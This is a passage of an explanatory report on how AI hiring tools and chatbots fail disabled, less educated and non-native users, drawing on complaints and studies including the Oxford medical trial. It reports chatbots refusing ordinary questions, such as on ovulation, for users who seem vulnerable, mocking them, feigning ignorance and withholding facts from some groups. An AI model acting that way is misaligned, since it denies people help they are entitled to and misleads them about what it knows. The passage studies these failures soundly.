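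A blind candidate described taking a test of spoken English that came with stern warnings against having other applications open. The candidate closed the screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. Another candidate, who couldn't hold a phone or turn their head to the right, reported needing a caregiver's help to submit a video of their face from a range of angles, which was required before the interview. Both got through only because they had someone to ask. The survey would count neither as excluded, and an employer looking at completion rates would see nothing wrong.

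A third candidate, who was blind, had to answer questions about images. The candidate could access the test only through AI and used ChatGPT to describe the images, but the descriptions kept changing. The candidate suspected that this was why they didn't get the job.

The best-documented dispute over such an interview involves the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplies a platform for recorded video interviews. In March 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint, which contains allegations rather than findings, on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent.

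According to the complaint, D.K. had worked for Intuit for five tax seasons, received bonuses and applied for promotion in 2024 with her manager's encouragement. The next step was a HireVue interview with about a dozen video questions. D.K. asked for a human captioner. Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles, but D.K. found no option to turn them on and had to rely on Chrome's less accurate automatic captions. Intuit rejected her in August. A later email advised her to answer more concisely and to "practice active listening".

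The ACLU also alleges that HireVue's software probably transcribed D.K.'s answers badly and scored her on the result. As evidence that Intuit knew of the risk, the ACLU describes an earlier Intuit system that checked whether staff were following a script. The system misinterpreted D.K.'s speech and wrongly recorded her as departing from the script. Intuit responded by moving her from phone calls to text chat.

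Intuit and HireVue both say the complaint is entirely without merit. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI assessment in this interview. Intuit told HR Dive that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If HireVue's answer is true, the allegation about automatic scoring fails. The allegation about captions could still stand, because D.K. needed to understand the questions whether software or a person judged her answers. The email doesn't show which of them did. D.K. believed that HireVue's software wrote it, partly because the wording was generic, but a person could have sent the same advice. The companies' records should show whether any scoring software ran. If it did, comparing its transcript with the recording would show how many of her words it got wrong.

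The ACLU took the case to Colorado's civil rights agency and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work. In November 2025, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a case page by Public Justice, which helps represent D.K., listed no outcome. The federal part of the case may have become harder. D.K.'s claim of race discrimination rests on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others whatever the employer intended. The law firm Seyfarth's review *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC used a September 2025 closure policy to dismiss another worker's charge, which concerned unequal effects on women. Her lawsuit against the policy was at an early stage. D.K.'s disability claims and her case in Colorado have other legal grounds.

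In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California to investigate Emotify, a test in which job candidates match facial expressions to emotions. The complaint argues that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. These candidates can operate every control but have difficulty with what the test measures, so captioning or keyboard support would not remove that difficulty.

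### When AI opens a way in

AI also removes barriers, often ones that other software creates. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 44% of disabled participants used AI to describe images and 43% used AI captions. Blind and low-vision participants used voice assistants for more kinds of tasks than people without disabilities did, including checking the news and dictating messages.

In *From Struggle to Success*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with AskEase, an add-on they built for the NVDA screen reader to help people use unfamiliar programs. When a user asks for help, AskEase collects a screenshot, the position of the keyboard focus and the screen reader's recent output. It looks up the program's documentation, and a language model then writes instructions as keyboard steps. The user can hear them one at a time without leaving the program.

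In a test of AskEase, twelve screen reader users tried unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel. Each had 20 minutes for two tasks with AskEase and 20 minutes for two similar tasks with their usual tools. The group completed 18 of 24 tasks with AskEase and 6 of 24 without it. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with AskEase. The order varied between participants, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference.

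Eight participants consulted chatbots as part of their usual tools, so much of AskEase's advantage came from how it gathered information and presented its answers. The chatbots tended to give long replies with instructions to click on things, and only two participants told them that they used a screen reader or asked for non-visual instructions. One participant did better without AskEase, completing both tasks by having a coding agent write Python scripts.

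AskEase also made mistakes. It gave one participant an Excel formula that referred to the wrong cell, and in a separate test on Chrome it invented menu paths and shortcuts. The study was run by the tool's developers and had twelve people try it for 20 minutes, so it can't show how often such errors would mislead someone at work. But the difference in completed tasks is large, and outside researchers could check it because the code is public.

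About 19% of disabled people who used AI image descriptions had been harmed by a mistake or had their lives made harder by one, as had about 16% of those who used AI captions. These are rough estimates that combine the survey's usage rates with its counts of harmful mistakes. One caption user got the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. Disabled people rated image descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled people did, but captions as less accurate. The American Foundation for the Blind suggests that disabled people can detect caption errors more easily than errors in image descriptions, which fits the verification problem described earlier.

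An imperfect tool can still be a clear gain if the person keeps every option they had before. AskEase leaves the original program unchanged, and users who distrust its advice can ignore it. But the person loses an option when an organisation offers the new tool instead of something that worked. D.K. says she asked for a human captioner and got automatic captions.

Suppose that 95 of 100 deaf applicants can follow an interview with a human captioner and 60 can follow it with automatic captions. If an employer offers both, at least 95 can follow. If it replaces the captioner with automatic captions, only 60 can. The automatic captions are the same in both cases, so the employer can't determine from a test of their accuracy whether introducing them will help or harm.

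But human help is often scarce. If captioners are available for only 40 of the 100 interviews, about 38 applicants can follow theirs. Automatic captions for everyone would raise this to 60, and keeping the captioners while using automatic captions for the other 60 interviews would raise it to about 74. Replacing captioners with software is therefore sometimes an improvement, but it is rarely the best way to use the software. Employers will also obviously be tempted to stop paying captioners once software can replace them.

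Software that automatically repairs inaccessible websites, known as an overlay, carries a similar risk. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which overlays conflicted with screen readers and led companies to believe wrongly that they had complied with accessibility rules. They recommend that developers build accessible programs and write accessible documentation even when users have an assistant like AskEase.

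### What accessibility law requires

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers certain consumer products and services, including computers, smartphones, e-books, banking and online shopping. It doesn't name chatbots, but it covers a bank's chatbot as part of the banking service. For a general-purpose chatbot, the pages where a consumer signs up and pays count as online selling, but it is less clear that the Act covers the conversation itself. Very small service companies are exempt, and some contracts made before the start date can continue unchanged until 2030.

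The United States has no general federal standard for the design of private companies' apps. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology, and its current technical standards have applied since January 2018. Google tested Gemini against these standards and their European counterpart, EN 301 549. Public buyers use conformance reports from such tests to compare products. A rating of "Partially Supports" doesn't rule out a sale, because an agency can buy a product that doesn't fully meet the standards if no other product on the market better meets both the standards and the agency's needs.

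American employers have firmer duties. The employment rules of the Americans with Disabilities Act have applied to larger employers since 1992 and to those with at least 15 staff since 1994. Shock and Silverman explain that employers must provide reasonable accommodations and must not use tests that screen out disabled people unless the criteria are job-related. These rules cover automated tests, and lawyers quoted by HR Dive warn that an employer can be liable for a tool that another company built. The EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on AI and discrimination, but the law has not changed.

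These duties depend heavily on the applicant, who has to know that an accommodation is available, ask for it in time and accept the risk of looking difficult to a possible employer. D.K. knew whom to email because she already worked at Intuit. According to the complaint, her interview invitation gave an address for technical support but no information about accommodations. She feared that asking Intuit to waive the HireVue interview would hurt her chances, so she did not ask.

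Audits could find such problems before an applicant complains, but only if they test for them. New York City has required employers to audit automated hiring tools since 2023. The audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by disability, so an employer could pass with a video interview that deaf candidates cannot follow.

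## When the same question gets a different answer because of who asks

Someone who can access and use a chatbot may still get a worse answer than another person who asks the same question. Chatbots have clues about who is asking, including what users say about themselves, how they write and what the service has stored from earlier conversations. A model can use these clues to pitch an explanation at the right level, but they may also lead it to answer wrongly or refuse to answer.

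Researchers test for this by changing who appears to be asking a question. They start with questions that have known answers, then either add a short description of the user before each one or reword it in a different style. They send every version to the same model, along with the original question as a control, and compare accuracy and refusals. If the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking, any difference beyond chance comes from the description or the wording.

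Accuracy alone can mislead because refusals are usually scored as wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in the control and 80 right when the user mentions leaving school at 14. The model may have refused ten questions it could answer, or given ten more wrong answers. Wrong answers are probably worse for someone who can't check them, since a person who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

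### Biographies before exam questions

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, ran this test at MIT on three models that were current in 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They put a short biography of the person asking before each question. One described Dr Sharon Williams, a Harvard-educated neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, a man from a small Russian village who had little schooling, writes imperfect English and likes fishing and old cars.

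All three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both. On SciQ the differences were generally smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant in this comparison.

Alexei and Dr Williams differ in many ways, so the researchers also wrote biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, varying only education and country.

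| Correct answers on SciQ | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

Compared with the control, Claude scored 0.8 points lower for the more educated Iranian user and 3.9 points lower for the less educated American. Those drops add up to 4.7 points, but Claude scored 26.3 points lower for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama 3 scored 21 points lower for a well-educated American, which is hard to explain as a bias against vulnerable people. Any biography seems to have distracted it. A second control with an irrelevant biography would help separate distraction from discrimination.

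Claude also refused less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. Its refusal rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for highly educated foreigners, so the increase appeared only when a user had both traits. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreigners slightly less often than when there was no biography.

Some of the refused questions were ordinary science. In the control condition, Claude correctly said that nuclear bombs release much more of their energy as heat than conventional ones do, but it told a less educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. It also declined to tell a less educated foreign user when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle.

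Poole-Dayan and colleagues read through the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users, and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. Several of these replies were in broken English. When asked about investing, Claude replied that people in "my village" didn't worry about such complicated money matters. It may have been speaking as the user instead of to him. If so, developers could reduce the problem by marking more clearly who is speaking. Whatever the cause, a real user like Alexei would have found the reply useless and probably insulting.

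Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may be partly responsible. In this kind of training, people rate a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones they rated highly. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Training might also discourage a model from answering people who seem likely to misunderstand. Prejudice in the training text could add to both effects.

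The study didn't test these explanations. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on human feedback, yet GPT-4 refused almost nobody, so feedback training in general can't fully explain Claude's refusals. A better test would give a single model the same biographies before and after feedback training.

The researchers concede that people rarely introduce themselves like this and that their computer-written biographies may exaggerate stereotypes. They argue that the results still matter because services such as ChatGPT now remember details about users. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) put user profiles into the memory of 15 models and asked them questions about emotions. The profiles significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, nearly always lowering it. Several of the stronger models did better for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers.

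### What newer models do

No one seems to have repeated the MIT experiment exactly on the leading models of 2026. The closest study, *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), put descriptions of users before factual questions and tested six models. Many of the descriptions had nothing to do with the question. For example, an aspiring shipbroker asked which university a particular scientist had attended. On biomedical questions, an unrelated description cut Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from 40% to 18%. Newer models lost less accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 53% to 44%, Llama 4 Maverick from 49% to 45% and DeepSeek-R1 from 45% to 42%. The accuracy of these three hardly changed on easier trivia questions.

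The researchers examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something it had answered without the description. One model refused to tell a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli (Greece's), saying it couldn't assist with illegal activities.

These results are mostly about distraction, since shipbrokers and safecrackers aren't among the vulnerable groups in the MIT study. But Akpinar and colleagues also varied the user's apparent reading level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 48.5% of difficult science questions correctly for users with a basic reading level and 53.8% for advanced readers. For all these figures, the researchers had told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant, which generally helped but didn't remove the differences.

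Refusals of ordinary questions have become rare in some newer models. *HealMed* (2026) asked medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall and 2% in Zulu, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *KatotohananQA* (2025) found an average gap of about 11 points between truthfulness in English and Filipino across the models it tested, but no gap for GPT-5. Both studies varied the language of the questions without describing the user, and the refusal figures don't cover Claude. These results make an 11% refusal rate seem less likely today, but don't rule it out.

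Differences by stated identity haven't disappeared either. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open-weight models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. When the user's introduction said "Black" instead of "White", Gemma 3's refusal rate rose by 7.5 percentage points. Qwen 3 never refused. The study defined refusal broadly, and nearly all the cases were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than statements that the request broke a rule, though the user would still have had to ask again.

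A single test like this can easily give the wrong impression of a model. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and employment law to models including GPT-5.2. They signalled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement. For each question, they measured how much the answer differed from the one the model gave with no signal.

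With the same type of signal, answers shifted in almost the same way for Black and white users (a correlation of 0.98). For users of the same race, the correlation between different types of signal was only 0.66. How the model learned about the user therefore mattered more than which race the signal suggested. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. A test that uses only names could miss bias in a model that treats people differently when they state their race, and tests for bias based on schooling may well have the same limitation.

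### Plain wording and expert prompts

People also phrase questions differently, even if they say nothing about themselves. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how phrasing affects answers to medical exam questions from the MedQA collection. GPT-5.5 rewrote each question as a person with low literacy, an everyday user or an educated non-specialist might put it, under instructions to keep every symptom, treatment and answer option. An expert version kept the original question but added instructions to reason systematically before answering. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, then answered all the versions.

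| Low literacy | Original question | Everyday user | Educated user | Expert prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82.4% | 82.6% | 82.7% | 82.9% | 83.4% |

The gap between the lowest and highest scores is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.9. It was the only statistically significant difference among ten comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The comparisons overlap, so the actual figure is lower, but the evidence for this gap is still weak.

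Most of the gap isn't about literacy anyway. The expert version beat the original question by 0.8 points with the same clinical wording, while the low-literacy version fell only 0.2 points below the original. A company could add the reasoning instructions for everyone. GPT-5.4-mini apparently understood plain language nearly as well as medical language, at least when the question contained all the facts. (Real people often leave facts out, which the next section covers.)

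Jin and colleagues also propose a measure of how evenly a model serves different groups, the Prompt Equity Score:

score = 1 − (standard deviation of the groups' accuracies ÷ their mean)

The low-literacy and expert versions have a mean accuracy of 82.9, and each is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The score is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 82.9, or about 0.994. The score across all five versions is 0.996, because the three in the middle reduce the spread.

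A high score doesn't mean that a model serves anyone well.

| Accuracy for two groups | Score |
|---|---|
| 82.4% and 83.4% | 0.994 |
| 70% and 90% (invented) | 0.875 |
| 30% and 30% (invented) | 1.000 |

Both groups in the second row are far better off than those in the third, yet the third row has a perfect score. A company could raise its score by making answers worse for expert users. The score also depends on whether one counts correct answers or mistakes. The low-literacy and expert versions got 17.6% and 16.6% of questions wrong, and putting those error rates into the formula gives 0.971. Reporting the accuracy for the worst-served group and the gap between groups separately would be more informative.

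To narrow the gap, Jin and colleagues had a language model rewrite each request before it was sent to GPT-5.4-mini. The rewriting tidied the wording, organised the facts under headings and added standard guidance on reasoning. Accuracy rose to 83.4% for the low-literacy version and 83.9% for the expert version, which halved the gap. No difference between groups remained statistically significant. However, the confidence interval for the difference between these two versions ran from 1.8 points worse for low literacy to 0.8 points better, so the original one-point gap could remain.

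The everyday and educated versions also improved, so some of the benefit may have come from the reasoning guidance, which doesn't require changing the user's words. Rewriting can change what someone meant, and Jin and colleagues warn that it may omit clinical details or misinterpret an ambiguous request.

One of their examples shows how this could happen. The rewriting model turned "3 HIV medicines" into "three-drug antiretroviral regimen". That was correct for the exam question, but a patient who says "3 HIV medicines" might mean three tablets, and a single HIV tablet can contain several drugs. The service could show the patient the new wording and ask whether it is right. But the people most likely to need the rewriting are also the least able to correct it, because they may not know words like "antiretroviral".

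### Help with writing

Wording may matter more when someone wants help with a piece of writing. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real requests from Chinese into English at different levels of fluency. They sent 5,000 of these translations to 34 open-weight models, and another model graded the replies out of five. Fluency had several components, each with four levels, and moving up one level on a component raised the reply's grade by 0.04 to 0.14 points.

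A tenfold increase in model size raised quality by about 0.21 points. At the top of the range, moving from the lowest level to the highest would add 0.42 points, as much as making the model 100 times larger. This comparison probably overstates the effect of English alone. Content, which includes how fully the writer develops an idea, was one of the strongest components, so a low-scoring request may have asked for something vaguer. The automatic grades also agreed only moderately with human grades.

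The models tended to copy weak organisation and limited vocabulary into their replies, but generally not spelling and grammar mistakes. Someone who asks for help because their English is poor may therefore get back a correctly spelled letter with the same muddled structure. They could ask for a better draft if they can tell that the first one needs work.

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied wording that earlier research associates with women or men. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and words such as "we" and "our", which women use more on average. The other was more direct.

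The four models they tested generally gave plainer replies to the first version, and GPT-4's were also less formal. The style of the request explained only part of the difference. Asking for the letter to end with a man's or a woman's name had almost no effect, so a test that varied only names would have missed the difference.

It isn't clear how much harm this does. A plainer email may well be better, and the study didn't test which drafts recruiters or managers preferred. In the published example, the reply to the "let's" version opens with an offer to help before the draft begins, and some of the measured difference may come from openings like this. The rewritten requests also used more hedges and tag questions than real requests usually do. In one large collection of chats, hedges appeared in about 5% of cases and tag questions in under 1%. All four models are now old. But a less formal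 job application could lose someone an interview, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect that writing "maybe we could" in the request had affected the draft.

### When adapting a reply is a service

Some answers should depend on who is asking. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) assessed real conversations from four countries in the Global South, with and without the user's health history. One reply encouraged a Brazilian user to lower their boundaries and become closer to a relative. It scored 7 for safety without the history but 1, the minimum, with it, because the relative had abused the user in childhood. A model that ignored this history to treat everyone the same would give dangerous advice.

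Akpinar and colleagues argue that a model may adapt the phrasing and complexity of an answer but should keep the facts the same. This works for exam questions, but in personal advice the facts that matter can change with the person. A better rule is that a detail about the user should change the substance of an answer only if it affects which answer is right. For example, childhood abuse clearly affects whether a user should become closer to the abuser, while living in a village does not affect when ovulation occurs.

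*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) shows that models can also leave out facts for people who seem to need less help. It tested how six models, including GPT-5.5, answered questions about quitting smoking for 12 kinds of user. Every model except GPT-5.5 gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than it gave novices, on matters such as prescription drugs, health risks and telephone quit lines. A doctor might prefer not to be told that smoking is harmful, but someone who mentions expertise to get a more detailed answer could end up with less information.

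A checklist can help show whether a model is adapting its answer or withholding information. Suppose a good answer about quitting smoking should cover five points, including which drugs can help and where to get support. If a novice gets all five in everyday words and a nurse gets all five in technical terms, the model has adapted its answer. If the nurse gets only three without asking for a short answer, the model has withheld information. Counting the points is fairly easy, but deciding which belong on the list takes expert judgement.

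*Same Question, Different Answers* tried a similar idea as a remedy, using an instruction that set a "factual floor", the minimum content every user should get. The instruction narrowed the gap between experts and novices in three of the five affected models. Some people then have to read things they already know, but that seems a small drawback next to the risk of missing a treatment.

Safety can justify different treatment, but it doesn't usually require leaving a topic out altogether. The same study found that models withheld the names of drugs from teenagers. Some drugs for quitting smoking may be unsuitable at that age, but a model could explain this and suggest seeing a doctor, so that the teenager knows treatment exists and whom to ask. Telling teenagers to ask follow-up questions doesn't solve the problem, because those who get only general encouragement don't know that anything is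 missing.

Letters and emails also have a reader who isn't the user. Van Koevering and Field suggest training models to write for that reader instead of following the style of the request. Their tests indicate that this is feasible, because the models' replies to both sets of requests were already about equally polite, although one set of requests was much more polite than the other. Automatically making every request more direct would be cruder, and would override people who want their letter to sound warm or tentative. An applicant who hesitantly asks for a cover letter probably still wants a confident one, while someone who asks the model to polish their own draft may want to keep its tone.

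## Why people fail to get help that the model could give

Rewording a medical exam question hardly affects a model's answer if the question still contains every fact. But people with a real problem seldom start with a complete question. They have to decide whether a chatbot can help, what to tell it and how much to trust its reply. Even someone who can pay for a system and use it easily may get these decisions wrong.

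### What elicitation requires

A user first needs some idea of what the system can do. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), participants were asked to reproduce a picture with an image generator, without knowing which model they had. Those with the better model wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the difference grew over successive attempts. They apparently discovered that it could follow detailed instructions. Someone who tries a system once with a short request may never learn that.

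Users often have to choose a model as well, though a better one may help them less than its test scores suggest. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o was 32 percentage points more accurate when the models worked alone, but the difference was only about six points when people worked with them.

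Supplying the right facts is harder, because users may not know which ones matter. *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide to writing prompts, lists this among users' typical difficulties. For example, in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) told ChatGPT that they were throwing up and that it might be food poisoning. ChatGPT recommended fluids, rest and bland food, listed some warning signs, and only then asked about other medical conditions.

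Vomiting can be a sign of a dangerous complication in someone with diabetes who has missed an insulin injection. The patient would know about the missed injection but might not realise it was relevant, and might stop reading the model's answer before reaching a question about it.

A user may also need to follow up when a reply misses the point. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) includes messages in which students corrected ChatGPT, such as "no i mean without using boolean". That student could see the problem, but patients often can't, because advice about the wrong illness can look sensible.

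Finally, the user has to judge the reply. Someone who misses a doubtful claim may act on it instead of asking again. Doctors have trouble with this too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on 16 questions each, without warning them that some of the model's answers or sources were wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall, but they relied on it even when it was mistaken.

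### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured how much people lose at these stages in their trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

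Participants imagined having the symptoms. The researchers collected 600 responses for each of the three models and 600 for the control group, whose members mostly used search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Chatbot users could send as many messages as they liked.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model received the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
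| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate fell by 26 points between the first two rows and by at least another 34 between the second and third, so judging and using the replies was a bigger problem than giving the models enough information. If participants had told the models everything but made the same use of the replies, at most about 48% would have named a relevant condition. If they had told the models only what they did but picked out a relevant condition whenever one came up, 69% would have named one.

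The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Part of the final drop also comes from the scoring, which favours longer lists because a list counts as correct if it contains one correct condition.

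The control group was also better at naming the most serious conditions. It still did poorly, since the reported odds ratio implies that fewer than half of its answers named a relevant condition. Despite the control group's advantage, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, so a company that relied on users' recommendations would have missed the problem.

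The elicitation gap was much smaller for choosing the right level of care. On their own, the models chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. Participants using them did so in under 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Even someone who got everything the models could offer would have received the wrong recommendation more than 40% of the time. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgently they needed care.

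### What went wrong in the conversations

To find out why performance fell, the researchers read 30 of the 1,800 chatbot conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those conversations, sometimes because the model asked, but never did in the other nine. One person given the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

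Two people with the brain-bleed scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent replies to similar messages, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. GPT-4o advised the first person without asking how the headache began.

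Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. Two seem to have trusted the model because it sounded confident or human. The models also made mistakes. Two of them gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, and one recommended the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain. In some conversations the user noticed a mistake and steered the model back to the right answer.

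Thirty conversations are too few to show how common each problem was, but they do show that neither the user nor the model was solely at fault. Doctors ask about symptoms because patients may not know which ones matter.

### Cheaper tests did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues tried two ways of finding such failures without recruiting people, which would save developers a lot of time. They first gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while under 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly.

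They also ran 300 conversations in which a language model replaced the human participant and played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their choices about the level of care were also too uniform: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either always right or always wrong.

The simulations were a poor guide even to which scenarios people would find difficult. If simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another at choosing care, real participants did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the researchers found no relationship at all. But with only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are very uncertain. Some of the exam scores were too, since there were only six questions about tinnitus and one answer could change the score by 17 points. (The section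 on testing with real people and with simulated users covers later attempts.)

The trial is also limited because its participants were role-playing illness and received £2.25 however well they did. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The size of the elicitation gap is therefore uncertain, because these factors could affect the participants' results but not those of the models working alone. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, since both groups were role-playing. All the data date from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly.

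### Newer models

Most research on chatbots for checking symptoms can't show whether people get the help the model could give. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that this research relied mainly on people's reports of their own use and views, with some tests of outputs. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases. Each case began with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", followed by more serious facts.

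In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In 8 of the 12, they asked at least three questions whose answers could change how urgent the case was, often alongside the advice. All three models were more careful when the patient began with "chest hurt", so the danger was greatest when a serious problem sounded minor. Because the patients were scripted and simulated, the study can't show how many people would have stopped reading or followed the early advice.

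Hua and colleagues also cite a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the emergencies, the product recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. That figure may partly reflect the test's exam-like format, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues from a partial replication with other models.

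### Missing facts and awkward wording

The Oxford results suggest that missing facts and unused advice keep people from getting help far more than awkward wording does. When Jin and colleagues reworded complete medical questions, accuracy varied by only one point. But we can't conclude from this that missing facts and unused advice account for the other 59 points of the 60-point gap in Oxford. Jin and colleagues used a newer model, multiple-choice questions and wording written by another language model, and nobody in their study had to describe symptoms from memory or decide what to do with the reply.

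Wording can also matter more when a case is borderline. In the ChatGPT Health test, the advice in such cases often changed when the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. The change was usually towards less urgent care, even though the symptoms were the same.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy because the Oxford conversations are public. Researchers could take participants' real first messages and write two new versions of each, one with the missing facts added in the person's own style and one with the same facts in polished English. Sending all three versions to a current model would show how much each change helps. Testing whether people could then use the replies would still require participants.

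### Who has the skill

People who are good at solving a problem alone aren't always good at solving it with AI. Riedl and Weidmann analysed 11,008 answers that 667 people gave to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Participants worked alone first and then with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. They got 55.5% right alone, and the researchers estimate that GPT-4o raised this by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

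These participants gained from AI while the Oxford participants did not. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A multiple-choice question already contains the necessary facts and offers a short list of answers, so users can't leave out a symptom or forget to name a condition.

The researchers' statistical model gives each question a difficulty and each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The correlation between the abilities was 0.34, where 1 would mean they always rose together. It was 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone, so the two skills may overlap more than the first figure suggests. Even then, some people who did well alone did less well with AI, and vice versa.

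The people who did worst without AI gained the most from it. Riedl and Weidmann report that AI shrank the gap between the best and worst users by 59%, but that figure is the fall in variance, which is based on squared distances. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, fell by only about 35%. People who did well without AI also had less room to improve.

The researchers then looked for what the best users of AI did differently. They had language models rate each user's messages for signs of theory of mind, which here means thinking about what the AI knew and could do. Users with high ratings did better when working with AI, but not significantly better when working alone. The same user also tended to get better replies on questions where their messages were rated higher. Thinking about the AI may not have caused these better results, because a clear message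 could get both a high rating and a good reply.

Knowledge of the subject can also help people use a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed patients with or without a language model. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. Medical students know better than most people which symptoms matter and which diagnoses are plausible.

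But knowledge isn't always enough. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* gave some teams of students a model during simulated emergencies, and those teams were no faster or more accurate than teams without one. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. Observers suspected that students wrote poor prompts and relied too much on the model, though they didn't measure either. Stopping to consult a chatbot is also less suited to an emergency than to a difficult diagnosis.

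### Whether better models close the gap

Jahani and colleagues offer a simple mathematical argument that better models should help less skilled users most. Suppose the quality of a result depends on the model's capacity θ, the user's skill s and the effort x that the user puts in:

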